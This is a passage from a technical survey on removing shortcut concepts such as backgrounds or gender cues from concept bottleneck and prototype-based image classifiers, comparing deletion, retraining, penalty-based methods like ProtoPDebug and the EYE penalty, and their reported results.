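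High agreement does not necessarily mean that the students judged the prototypes correctly. If the figure counts every prototype on which two students gave the same answer, and each student flagged one in twenty, random flagging would produce about 90% agreement. Two people can also agree on what a patch shows and both be wrong about what the score depends on. In the JPEG experiment, a careful reviewer would have approved prototypes that partly detected compression.

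A reviewer can reduce these errors by looking at many patches in their full photographs, since a single blue patch could be a wing or the sky. A prototype may also rely on a shortcut when its patch shows the bird, and to detect this the reviewer has to alter the image and measure the activation again. Saving a photograph at a different quality takes seconds, but replacing the background requires an outline of the bird. Neither test will find an artefact that nobody thought to alter.

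## Deleting undesired concepts, and why ordinary retraining can bring the shortcut back

A person who finds "lake" among a model's evidence for "waterbird" can correct a single prediction or change the model itself. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* calls the first a local edit, because it affects one image, and the second a global edit, because it affects every image.

### Correcting one prediction at a time

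In the invented bird model, a local edit corrects only one prediction. The model's total for "waterbird" is 2 × beak + 1 × beach, with a cut-off of 1.5. A waterbird on land has a beak score of 0.6 and a beach score of 0, so its total is 1.2 and the model classifies it as a landbird. If a user raises the beak score to its true value of 1, the total becomes 2.0 and the label is right. But the encoder and the weights have not changed, so the next waterbird on land also gets 1.2. Enouen and Galhotra give this as the reason for editing the model instead.

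Correcting concept scores does not change the weights the classifier gives them, so it cannot fix every error. When a landbird stands in front of water, its "beach" score of 1 is accurate, and the fault is in the weight on "beach".

Correcting a score can also make a prediction worse. Suppose the encoder mistakes sandy ground behind a waterbird for a beach and scores "beak" at 0.6 instead of 1. The total is 2 × 0.6 + 1 = 2.2, so the label is right even though both scores are wrong. A user who corrects only "beach" lowers the total to 1.2 and makes the label wrong. Correcting "beak" as well raises the total to 2.0 and makes the label right again.

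In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They define the harm of correcting a set of concepts as the model's average loss after the correction minus its average loss before. On CUB, they trained models on 80 lists of 50 concepts, with extra unnamed units, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders.

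Some of the models were trained with an additional loss, proposed by Espinosa Zarlenga, that teaches a model to predict well when every named concept has its true value. With this loss, the average harm from complete corrections fell from 0.0198 to −0.0019. But in 91.2% of the correction orders, the model still did worse at some point than it did with no corrections. When Verghese and colleagues added a penalty for every step that raised the loss, that share fell to 51.4%.

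These percentages make the problem look larger than it is, because they count even tiny increases in loss. Without the penalty, the largest harm along an order averaged 0.0054, under 1% of the roughly 0.74 loss of uncorrected models in a similar experiment. The theoretical result is more serious. Verghese and colleagues prove that a model can satisfy Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for benign leakage almost exactly and still suffer arbitrarily large harm, measured by squared error. The inference layer may have learned to combine the unnamed units with the encoder's mistakes, and a correction fixes the mistakes without changing the unnamed units.

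Low harm is not enough either, according to Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*. They separate the corrections that raise the loss from those that lower it:

corrected loss = uncorrected loss + harm − useful gain

Corrections would neither harm nor help a model that ignored them all. A model with poor initial predictions can also show little harm, because it has fewer correct predictions to lose.

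Lai and colleagues tested this on breast ultrasound images with six expert-annotated concept fields, such as the shape and margin of a lesion. They compared training on the average loss over possible corrections with training on the worst loss, starting both models from the same uncorrected predictions. Worst-case training reduced harm in all 21 comparisons but reduced useful gain by more. On the largest dataset, harm fell by 0.039 and useful gain by 0.073, so the corrected loss rose by 0.034.

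They also repeated the CUB experiment with the penalty. It lowered harm for all 80 concept lists, but the loss was also higher for all 80, and most of that increase was present before any corrections. They could match the penalized model's largest harm by shrinking the unpenalized model's response to corrections, typically to 13% of its original size. The shrunken model had the lower loss, so the penalty had not made corrections more useful.

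The difference was in the same direction in all 21 clinical comparisons, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the comparisons share images and models, and the models predicted the concepts poorly. In a separate test on 146 cases, the difference was again in that direction but could have been due to chance.

### Setting weights to zero

The simplest global edit is removal, which sets a concept's weights in the inference layer to zero. Suppose a PIP-Net prototype of a hospital's metal token contributes 2.0 to a total of 3.1 for "pneumonia". Disabling it leaves 1.1 and changes none of the other contributions. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), a study of chest X-ray classifiers, points out that PIP-Net's prototypes can only add evidence for a class. Removing one can therefore only lower a class's total. Enouen and Galhotra note that Nauta and colleagues have studied this kind of removal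 in PIP-Nets trained on medical images.

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* reports tests of removing concepts from one class at a time. The researchers built ten tasks from MetaShift, and in each the photographs of one class changed between training and testing. In one task, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, but no test photograph of a table did. The researchers set the weight of "dog" to zero for the class "table" and made the equivalent edit in the other tasks. Average accuracy rose from 65.6% to 68.6%.

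Removal also leaves the edited class with less total weight than the others, so the researchers scaled up its remaining positive weights to restore the original sum. If the weights were 3, 2 and 1 and the user removed the first, the other two would become 4 and 2. This raised accuracy to 75.0%, compared with 85.9% for a model they retrained on images from the test setting.

The invented model shows what the rescaling does. Removing "beach" and restoring the sum of the weights changes the total to 3 × beak:

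| Image | Total after removal | Total after removal and rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Landbird on water | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Landbird on land | 0 | 0 |

Rescaling improves accuracy because it puts all four totals on the correct side of the original cut-off, 1.5, whereas removal alone left waterbirds on land below it. But rescaling also increases indirect reliance on the background. Changing the background now moves the total by 1.2 instead of 0.8, because water's contribution to the "beak" score is multiplied too.

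The researchers then asked 30 machine-learning practitioners to choose which concepts to remove, without telling them what the shortcut was. For each of nine tasks, the participants saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for the affected class. They removed 3.65 on average, in about 34 seconds. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, while removing the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%. Every participant raised the average accuracy across the nine tasks, but only eight participants raised it on every task. These figures leave out the other classes, where the edits may have caused new errors.

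The researchers also edited a hybrid model, which adds a direct connection from the network's internal values to the label. In the first experiment, removal and rescaling improved it less than the plain model, from 65.7% to 71.3%. They attribute the smaller gain to the direct connection still carrying information about the removed concept. But in the study with participants, the hybrid gained nearly as much as the plain model (9.4 points against 9.9), so the connection does not always undo the edit.

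### Adjusting the other weights

Deleting a concept leaves the remaining weights at values that were learned with that concept present. Retraining would adjust them, and *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) estimates the result without retraining. It uses influence functions, which approximate how a trained model's parameters would change if part of the training loss were removed. If g is the gradient of the removed part and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, the parameters shift by roughly H⁻¹g.

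Deleting a concept also changes the size of the inference layer, which complicates the calculation. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proves that, for a linear layer, deleting a concept gives the same loss as setting its score to zero on every image. The method can therefore do the calculation at the original size and drop the unused weights afterwards.

Influence functions are suited to removing a concept with faulty annotations, which is one of the method's intended uses. They are less suited to removing shortcuts, because they approximate the model that retraining on the same data without the concept would produce. If retraining would bring the shortcut back through another concept, an accurate approximation of the retrained model will have the shortcut too.

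Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, search among models that fit the training data about equally well, which they call a Rashomon set. Finding every such network is impractical, so they keep ProtoPNet's encoder and prototypes fixed and vary only the weights of the inference layer. Near the best weights w*, the training loss is approximately quadratic, and the acceptable weights w are those that satisfy

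½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ allowed increase in loss

This region is an ellipsoid. To remove a prototype, the method keeps only the part of the region where that prototype's weight is zero. If there is no such part, it warns the user that every acceptable model uses the prototype.

An example with two prototypes shows how removing one changes the best weight for the other. Suppose both prototypes have a weight of 1, the second derivative of the loss with respect to each weight is 1, and the cross-derivative is ρ, which is high when the prototypes are active on the same images. If the user removes the second prototype, the best weight for the first becomes 1 + ρ, and the loss rises by ½(1 − ρ²).

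| ρ | Weight of the remaining prototype | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.10 |

Removing a prototype therefore raises the loss least when another prototype can supply the same signal. In one of Donnelly and colleagues' models, removing prototype 414 roughly doubled the weight of prototype 415, although the two looked fairly different. Such a shift helps if the second prototype shows a bird's wing, but not if it shows another patch of water. The loss is the same in either case if the wing and the water predict the training labels equally well.

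To test the method with users, Donnelly and colleagues added coloured squares to the training images of 100 CUB species, with a different colour for each species. They asked 31 people to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. Participants removed 81 on average, and the computation took about two minutes in total. Accuracy on validation images fell by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 6.4 when the researchers only set the same weights to zero. The instructions did not cover prototypes that responded partly to a square and partly to the bird, so the model could still rely on the squares to some extent.

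The researchers also tried setting the removed prototypes' weights to zero and retraining the inference layer with a penalty on those weights. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, but when they tested this approach on other models, the "removed" prototypes regained some weight. A penalty discourages nonzero weights but doesn't rule them out, so training restores a weight wherever doing so reduces the classification error by more than it increases the penalty.

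Donnelly and colleagues trained a skin-lesion classifier with 21 prototypes and flagged ten that lay outside the lesion or duplicated another. The method removed nine of them, and test accuracy rose slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. It reported that the tenth could not be removed. When the researchers removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

They present this warning as protection against an unreasonable edit, but a strong shortcut would trigger it too. In Waterbirds, the model most in need of correction is one that depends on the background, and it will fit the training data much worse without it. The warning shows only that the current prototypes cannot replace the concept, which may still be a shortcut. In such cases, the method can draw extra candidate prototypes from random patches of the training images, but these may show background too.

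### Suppressing a direction inside the network

All these edits need a person to identify the undesired concept. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) look for it automatically in ordinary image classifiers, using images labeled by class but not by shortcut. For each class, they cut patches from the images that the network assigns to that class. They then break the network's internal values for these patches into about ten directions, each of which can only add to the representation. On Waterbirds, one direction might represent feathers and another the sea.

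They identify the suspicious directions from the network's errors. For each misclassified image, they slightly adjust the internal values in the way that most improves the prediction, without changing the network's weights. If the network relies on the sea, this adjustment tends to switch the sea direction on for missed waterbirds and off for landbirds misclassified as waterbirds. A direction's score is the average of how often these two changes occur. If the sea direction switched on for 80% of the missed waterbirds and off for 60% of the misclassified landbirds, its score would be 0.7.

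Vitry and colleagues subtract every direction with a score above 0.55 from the model's internal values for each new image, then rescale the result to its original length. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 45.9% to 63.8%, while suppressing the same number of random directions gave 43.7%. On CelebA, it rose from 43.4% to 53.8%, but the comparison with random suppression is weak because random suppression gave 45.4% with a standard deviation or error of 17.9 points between runs. The directions suppressed on CelebA correlated little with gender and seemed to represent hair shape and length.

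The method needs enough errors to analyse, and a direction may mix the shortcut with useful features. Vitry and colleagues did not test it on concept-based models. In principle, it could remove shortcut signals that remain after undesired concepts are deleted, because subtracting "sea" inside the encoder would remove it from both the "beak" and "beach" scores.

### Two ways that removal fails

Enouen and Galhotra tested removal in six debugging sessions for each combination of model and dataset. Computer science students chose the concepts to remove. The table gives worst-group accuracy before removal, after removal, and after ordinary retraining, meaning training again on the same biased data with no other correction.

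| Model and dataset | Original | Removal | Ordinary retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% |

Removal improved PIP-Net by about 2.5 points, which is similar to the variation between sessions. Its average accuracy on Waterbirds was still 18 points above its worst-group accuracy. The students agreed on nearly all the Waterbirds prototypes, so disagreement about what to delete does not explain the remaining gap. The gap probably remained because other prototypes still carried information about the background, as "beak" does in the invented model. Some waterbirds on land may also be hard to recognise for reasons unrelated to the background.

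Post-hoc CBM failed differently. It used only 10 to 30 concepts, far fewer than PIP-Net, and depended heavily on scene words. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that such a model relies on the shortcut instead of useful concepts, so removing the shortcut leaves it too little to predict with. The results also varied widely between sessions, with a standard deviation of 15.8 points for the 13.9% on Waterbirds. One likely cause is that the students agreed on only 51.4% of the Waterbirds concepts and 44.8% of the MetaShift ones, so the edited models lacked different concepts.

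Removing concepts can also bias a classifier toward one class. Enouen and Galhotra asked a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to choose the concepts to remove instead of the students. On CelebA, removing the concepts it chose lowered Post-hoc CBM's average accuracy from 76.2% to 19.9%. Random guessing between two classes would give 50%, so lost information alone can't explain the drop. The classifier's main evidence for dark hair had included "male face", "blackness", "box" and "building". Without most of that evidence, it probably labeled nearly everyone blond, which would be right for only about 15% of the training photographs.

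The two failures need different repairs. If deletion leaves too little information, adjusting the remaining weights or the cut-off can help, and ordinary retraining does both. But if another concept carries the shortcut, ordinary retraining does nothing to discourage the model from using it.

### What ordinary retraining restores

For Post-hoc CBM, Enouen and Galhotra retrained only the inference layer, which repaired most of the damage from removing concepts. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 33.2%, above the original 25.8%, and on MetaShift it returned almost exactly to its original level.

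The weights show that the shortcut came back through other scene concepts. On Waterbirds, users had removed scene words such as "harbor", "lake", "forest" and "tree". After retraining, the five most important concepts for "waterbird" included "water", and those for "landbird" included "bamboo". On MetaShift, the original model used "bookcase", a sign of an indoor scene, as evidence for "cat", and the retrained model used "bedroom".

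The penalty that keeps the inference layer sparse helps to explain these substitutions. When several concepts carry nearly the same information, the penalty favours putting most of the weight on a few of them and leaving the rest at or near zero. A reviewer sees only the few that the model uses. Deleting those makes the unused near-synonyms useful, so retraining shifts the weight to them. The full concept list for Waterbirds also contained "sea", "river" and "sand", so a reviewer would need to check the whole list, not only the concepts in use.

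Even that would not remove every substitute. The retrained model's evidence for "landbird" also included "green primary color". This is a reasonable concept for describing a bird, but CLIP may score it highly when the green comes from leaves in the background. A reviewer who read only the concept's name would probably keep it.

Other concepts do not always fully replace the deleted ones. On CelebA, with GPT-3.5-turbo choosing the concepts, retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 22.2%. "Male face" and "female face" disappeared from the most important concepts, and no equally direct sign of gender replaced them. The replacements for dark hair included "counter", "ceiling" and "pillar", which have no obvious connection to hair or gender.

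For PIP-Net, Enouen and Galhotra also retrained the encoder, for 30 more passes through the data. Worst-group accuracy on both datasets was lower than after removal alone, but by less than two points, which is only weak evidence of harm. Retraining clearly did not add to the gain from removal.

Once "beach" is deleted from the invented model, retraining the inference layer can double or halve the weight on "beak" and move the cut-off, but the score remains 0.6 parts true beak to 0.4 parts water. Retraining the encoder can change that mixture in either direction. It can increase water's share because water still predicts the label well in the biased data.

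### Gender in photographs of everyday activities

The same problem occurs when the undesired information is a person's gender. Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, using ImSitu, a collection of photographs labeled with activities such as "frying" and "pedaling". They kept the 200 most common activities and the images whose annotations describe the person as male or female. This left 20,792 photographs, 51.9% of which show men. Individual activities were less balanced. On average, the more common gender made up 61.5% of an activity's images.

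Their CBM used CLIP to score concepts that GPT-3 had generated for each activity. After filtering out long or repetitive phrases, they had 1,976 concepts, most of them objects or places, such as "kettle", "piano" and "beach". A sparse linear layer used the scores to predict one of the 200 activities. For comparison, they trained a black-box classifier directly on CLIP's internal representation of each image.

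Their measure of fairness is bias amplification. It starts from how well a separate predictor can guess a person's gender from the activity label alone. If most of the people labeled "frying" are women, even the correct labels reveal something about gender. The classifier's predicted labels may reveal more. Because a classifier also makes errors, the researchers scramble some of the correct labels at random until they are only as accurate as the classifier's. Bias amplification is then

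(gender guessed correctly from predicted labels) − (gender guessed correctly from scrambled true labels)

For example, if the two rates were 63% and 55%, bias amplification would be 8 percentage points. A classifier whose errors were unrelated to gender would score about zero.

The black-box classifier had an accuracy of 44.10% and a bias amplification of 8.68%. The CBM had 41.51% and 8.19%. Using CLIP to choose the activity directly, with no training on ImSitu, gave 30.74% and 7.12%. Much of the bias may therefore have come from CLIP. Most of the CBM's concepts do not refer to gender, yet classifying images through them reduced bias amplification by only about half a percentage point compared with the black-box classifier.

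One photograph of a person frying food suggests why. The CBM labeled it correctly, and the largest contributions came from the sensible concepts "a stove", "a kitchen" and "an oven". But 332 concepts contributed to the result, and the 307 smallest contributions added up to about as much as the eight largest. When Tong and colleagues kept only the top 25, the label changed to "cooking". Someone who read only the main concepts would have found the explanation convincing, even though those concepts alone did not determine the prediction.

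The researchers then tried removing concepts associated with gender. To find them, they trained the CBM to predict gender and looked at the concepts with the largest weights. Some were items of clothing, such as "a necktie" and "a blouse". Others were occupations, such as "a surgeon" and "a nurse", and some had no obvious link to gender, such as "clay" and "a goal". As an alternative, they used a language model to rate the concepts by meaning and removed the 46 rated most biased.

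After removal and retraining, the CBM was no fairer. Tong and colleagues suggest that it had learned to convey gender through other concepts. They then kept the original weights and set the scores of the undesired concepts to zero only at test time. Zeroing the 50 concepts found by the gender predictor reduced bias amplification by 0.5 points, and zeroing the 46 chosen by the language model reduced it by 0.3 points. Each edit lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points.

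The failure of retraining is unsurprising given how the concept scores are computed. The version of CLIP in these experiments represents an image with 512 numbers, and each concept score is a weighted sum of those numbers. With far more than 512 concepts, deleting 46 almost certainly leaves enough scores to reconstruct all 512 numbers, and therefore every deleted score. The sparsity penalty discourages this reconstruction, but a model that combines hundreds of small contributions can still approximate it.

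A top-k filter, which needs no gender labels, disrupts this by keeping only the k highest concept scores for each image and setting the rest to zero. One fixed set of sums can then no longer recover the original 512 numbers from the remaining scores. With k = 30, the CBM was 37.5% accurate, while a CBM with sparser weights and about 31 contributing concepts reached only 12%. Larger values of k increased both accuracy and bias.

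Tong and colleagues also used adversarial debiasing, which does need gender labels. A second network, the adversary, is trained to predict gender from the classifier's output. The classifier is trained to identify the activity while making the adversary's predictions fail.

| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box network | 44.10% | 8.68% |
| Black-box network, debiased | 42.83% | 7.21% |
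| CBM with sparse weights | 41.51% | 8.19% |
| CBM with sparse weights, debiased | 40.06% | 6.87% |
| CBM with top-k filter | 43.35% | 7.84% |
| CBM with top-k filter, debiased | 42.69% | 6.29% |

The best CBM amplified bias 28% less than the original black-box network and was 1.4 points less accurate. The top-k filter accounts for 0.84 points of the reduction and the adversary for the other 1.55. Debiasing helped the black-box network almost as much (1.47 points), so most of the gain did not depend on having readable concepts. The adversary's objective is also close to the bias measure, since both concern how well the output predicts gender, so a different measure of fairness might show a smaller gain.

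The concepts did make it possible to inspect what the debiasing had changed. For "frying", the concepts that gained the most influence were clearly associated with frying. Influence fell for concepts that could also indicate another activity, such as "a kitchen timer", which fits "cooking" equally well. But some large changes involved concepts unrelated to frying, so the concept names still did not fully explain how the model reached its predictions. Where gender labels are available, Tong and colleagues recommend adversarial debiasing and advise against deleting concepts.

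## Retraining with a penalty on undesired concepts

Ordinary retraining can bring a shortcut back because the shortcut lowers the classification error. Several methods therefore change what training minimises, by adding a charge for using whatever a person has ruled out:

loss = classification error + λ × use of the undesired concept

λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose one model uses the background and has an error of 0.10, while another uses only the bird and has an error of 0.15. Ordinary training favours the first. If the first model's use of the background measures 1 and the second's measures 0, any λ above 0.05 gives the second model the lower loss. Adversarial debiasing follows the same principle but measures use by the adversary's success. Other methods measure use in pixels, in prototypes, in everything outside a list of trusted concepts, or along a direction inside the network.

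### Penalties on pixels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, measured use by the gradient of the prediction, which is how fast the prediction changes as a pixel becomes brighter. An annotator gives each training image a mask, A, which is 1 for every pixel that should not matter and 0 for the rest. Training then minimises

classification error + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

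Here x_nd is pixel d of image n, and ŷ_nk is the model's predicted probability of class k for that image. The last term is a standard penalty on large weights, θ. The middle term is zero when small changes to the masked pixels leave the predicted probabilities unchanged. Images without a mask add nothing to it, so an annotator doesn't have to mask the whole training set.

In one test, Ross and colleagues used handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. The same kind of network reached 96% on digits without squares. When Ross and colleagues masked the squares in the training images, the penalty brought test accuracy back to that level.

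The usual way to choose the penalty weight λ₁, by accuracy on held-out data, favours a weak penalty when those data come from the same source, because they contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the classification error are about the same size. In their tests, values within a factor of ten of this point worked about as well, but a far larger value left the network no better than random guessing.

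The main drawback of this method is that it requires masks. Ross and colleagues made a set of 5-by-5-pixel images that a network could classify using either of two rules, one based on the corners and the other on three pixels in the top row. The network always learned the corner rule. Masking the corners made it switch to the other rule, but this took about 1,000 masked images, or 50 if every training batch included some.

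In those images the corners were always in the same place. In photographs, a pixel that shows water in one image may show a wing in the next, so a mask for the first image does not show which pixels to mask in the second. Bontempelli and colleagues' main objection to masks is that each image needs its own, and a large network needs many before it improves.

*IAIA-BL* (2021) applies the same idea to prototypes. It describes a version of ProtoPNet for mammograms, with masks that doctors drew. Bontempelli and colleagues write its penalty as

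(λ/N) Σ over images [ Σ over own-class prototypes ‖(1 − m) ⊙ a‖ + Σ over other prototypes ‖a‖ ]

where N is the number of images, a is a prototype's heat map, enlarged to the size of the image, and m is a mask that is 1 on the relevant pixels. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. Suppose that a heat map has only two active pixels, with a value of 4 on the lesion and 3 outside it. If the prototype belongs to the image's own class, the penalty counts only the part outside the lesion, which is 3. If it belongs to another class, the penalty counts everything, which is √(16 + 9) = 5.

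Doctors had to draw detailed masks for only some of the mammograms. *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (2021), a shorter account, reports that each training batch combined 75 images that had only an outline of the lesion with 10 on which a radiologist had marked the relevant part of its edge. Even with perfect masks, the penalty would have a weakness, because it acts on the heat map, and a prototype's score can depend on pixels that its heat map does not highlight.

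### ProtoPDebug

Bontempelli and colleagues designed ProtoPDebug to replace masks with feedback on the prototypes themselves. A session starts from a trained ProtoPNet and repeats four steps:

1. For each prototype, the program shows the user the training images that activate it most, with the active area highlighted.
2. If the user marks an active area as a shortcut, the program cuts out the box that contains 95% of the activation and stores its encoded form as a forbidden patch, either for one class or for all. The user can also store especially good areas as valid patches.
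3. The program fine-tunes the model with two extra losses, one for each list of patches.
4. The user inspects the new prototypes. The session ends when none of them shows a shortcut.

The first extra loss, the forgetting loss, is

(1/K) Σ over classes max act(p, f)

where K is the number of classes, p is any prototype of the class, f is any of its forbidden patches, and act is ProtoPNet's usual activation. In the example of the crested auklets with a blue square in every photograph, suppose that one of the auklet's prototypes lies at a squared distance of 0.01 from the square. Its activation is then 4.61. With five classes and no other forbidden patches, the forgetting loss is 4.61/5, or 0.92. Bontempelli and colleagues multiplied this loss by 100 in their bird experiments, which makes the charge 92. A model that guesses among five classes has a classification error of only about 1.6, so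 training will move the prototype away from the square. At a squared distance of 10, the charge falls to 1.9.

The penalty uses the maximum over all prototypes of the class, so if a second prototype moves closer to the square than the first, the penalty applies to it instead. Deleting a prototype does not prevent the model from relearning the shortcut, because any remaining prototype can learn it during retraining.

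The remembering loss is meant to stop the model from losing good prototypes over several rounds of correction:

−(1/K) Σ over classes min act(p, v)

where v is any valid patch of the class. Taken literally, this formula pushes every prototype of a class towards every valid patch. If the patches show a beak and a wing, it favours prototypes somewhere between the two over one prototype for each. This probably mattered little in the experiments, because Bontempelli and colleagues switched the remembering loss off for birds and used it with a small weight, 0.01, only in the last round of their X-ray test.

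### What ProtoPDebug achieved on birds and X-rays

For the first test, Bontempelli and colleagues took five species from CUB and added a coloured square to every training image of three of them, with a different colour for each species. The test images had no squares. ProtoPDebug received three corrections, one forbidden patch per colour, and matched the F1 score of a ProtoPNet trained on clean images. IAIA-BL with three masks did no better than an uncorrected ProtoPNet. It improved with masks on every training image but still did not match the model trained on clean images.

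The comparison favoured IAIA-BL in one respect, since the researchers chose its penalty strength using its F1 score on the test images. But the task suited ProtoPDebug because a coloured square, unlike the sea or a forest, looks the same wherever it appears, so a single cut-out can represent every instance. The corrected model also sometimes learned a prototype of water, which nobody had forbidden.

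The researchers also switched off projection, the stage in which ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the nearest patch of a training image. They had noticed that projection drew prototypes towards the shortcuts, which would have made the uncorrected ProtoPNet look worse than it should. Without projection, however, the experiment cannot show whether a correction would persist after that stage, which users would need to know if they want each prototype to correspond to a real patch.

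The second test used natural backgrounds. Bontempelli and colleagues pasted birds onto the backgrounds of other species to find species that a model tends to recognise by their surroundings. They compared ProtoPNets trained on whole photographs with ProtoPNets trained on the birds alone, and selected the 20 species with the largest difference in F1. They then trained a model on these 20 species and corrected it for the five whose recognition depended most on the background.

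The researchers recruited people without special training online to give the feedback. In each round, ten new participants judged whether patches showed part of a bird or only background, and a patch became forbidden when 80% of them chose background. They took six seconds per image on average and agreed on 96% of judgements. The uncorrected model had learned branches for two of the five species and sky for another. After the first corrections, a prototype of the sea appeared for the black-footed albatross. A second round of corrections removed the remaining shortcuts that participants could see.

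| Species | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Black-footed albatross | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Yellow-bellied flycatcher | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Green violetear | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Seaside sparrow | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Cliff swallow | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.69 |

Activation precision, the share of the strongest activation that falls on the bird, rose from 0.68 to 0.90. The ten values for individual prototypes before correction average 0.72, so the gain may be slightly smaller. Two species account for most of the improvement in F1. An earlier version of the experiment, which Bontempelli and colleagues reported in a preprint, started from the same scores but reached an average F1 of only 0.62, and F1 for the flycatcher rose by 0.02 instead of 0.26. The benefit appears to vary considerably between runs, and it would probably be smaller for species whose classification depends less on the background.

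In the third test, the model had to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The training set had 7,390 images without any disease and only 250 with COVID-19, and the test images came from other collections. Members of the laboratory gave the feedback and marked only obvious shortcuts, such as arms and areas outside the body. F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54.

The uncorrected model had an F1 of only 0.26 and labeled too many X-rays as COVID-19. If F1 is the average over the two classes, as it was in the test with coloured squares, a model that labeled every test image as COVID-19 would also score 0.26, and tossing a coin for each image would give about 0.49. The corrections therefore improved a model that had failed almost completely, but the corrected model was only a little better than chance.

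### The retest with PIP-Net

Enouen and Galhotra later applied the forgetting loss to PIP-Net, using the prototypes that the students in their debugging sessions had marked as undesired. Worst-group accuracy barely changed. It was 71.6% on Waterbirds, compared with 71.9% for the original model, and 52.4% on MetaShift for both. Deleting the same prototypes without retraining had given slightly better results. Enouen and Galhotra could not try the loss on Post-hoc CBM because the loss acts on the concept scores, and retraining a Post-hoc CBM changes only the inference layer.

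They did not investigate why the loss failed on PIP-Net, but the architecture is one likely reason. In ProtoPNet a prototype is a stored list of numbers, and Bontempelli and colleagues froze the main part of the encoder, so the simplest way to reduce the penalty was to move the prototype away from the forbidden patch. PIP-Net's prototype scores come directly from the encoder and add up to 1 in each grid cell. If training lowers a bamboo patch's score for one prototype, its scores for other prototypes must rise. Another prototype can then represent the bamboo, and the inference layer can give it a positive weight.

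Another difference is that the students gave feedback only once. In the test on natural backgrounds, the prototype of the sea appeared only after the first corrections, so a single round would have left it in place. A PIP-Net also has 100 to 200 prototypes, whereas participants in the earlier test dealt with two for each of five species.

Finally, the shortcut in Waterbirds is broader than a blue square, which a forbidden patch can rule out. "Land" covers bamboo, leaves, tree trunks and bare ground, all of which predict "landbird", so a few cut-outs may not be enough to represent it.

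The retest is better evidence of what to expect on a standard benchmark, because Bontempelli and colleagues chose the species on which their method had the most to correct. It is weaker evidence against ProtoPDebug as they designed it, to run in repeated rounds on a ProtoPNet. Nobody has shown that the forgetting loss improves worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with either architecture.

### Favouring known concepts

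These penalties depend on someone noticing the shortcut. In 2022, Wang, Jabbour and colleagues, in *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, proposed a penalty that does not. They assume that experts can supply some trustworthy concepts, and they charge the model for using anything else. The model computes its prediction from two sources:

prediction = θ_c · (known concept scores) + θ_x · (internal values of an ordinary network)

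The second source lets the model use evidence that experts did not list, so the model is not strictly concept-based. Wang and colleagues include this source because experts rarely know every useful sign of a disease, and a model restricted to their list is often less accurate.

They explain the problem with an example in which the label is the sum of a known concept C and an unlisted but legitimate feature U. In medical terms, C might be a bone spur, U an unlisted sign of arthritis, and the label the severity of the disease. A shortcut S, such as the type of scanner, always equals C in the training data. Every rule of the form

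(1 − t) × C + t × S + U

then fits the training data perfectly, whatever the value of t. The common penalty on squared weights selects t = 0.5. If a patient with a bone spur and no other sign has an X-ray from the other scanner, this rule predicts 0.5 instead of 1.

Wang and colleagues instead use the EYE penalty, which an earlier study had introduced for linear models:

J = ‖θ_x‖₁ + √(‖θ_x‖₁² + ‖θ_c‖₂²)

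Here ‖θ_x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights on the unlisted features, and ‖θ_c‖₂² is the sum of the squared weights on the known concepts. A weight of 1 by itself gives a penalty of 2 on an unlisted feature and 1 on a known concept. In the example, the rule with t = 0.5 has weights of 0.5 and 1 on the unlisted features S and U, and 0.5 on C. Its penalty is 1.5 + √(2.25 + 0.25), or 3.08. With t = 0 the penalty is 1 + √(1 + 1), or 2.41, so the retrained model stops using the scanner, S. It keeps U as long as λ is small, because its predictions would be wrong without U.

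They also tried a simpler method, which trains an ordinary CBM and then trains a second model to predict the remaining error. This works if the shortcut is unrelated to the unlisted features. Otherwise, the second model can use the shortcut to predict part of that error.

Wang and colleagues tested both methods by adding noise to the photographs in CUB. In the biased data, the amount of noise depended on the bird's attributes and so helped predict the species. The clean test set had no added noise.

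| Model | Accuracy, biased test set | Accuracy, clean test set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 75.7% | 55.8% |
| CBM | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Concepts and image, no EYE penalty | 76.0% | 69.7% |
| Concepts and image, EYE penalty | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| CBM plus a model of its errors | 75.6% | 76.0% |

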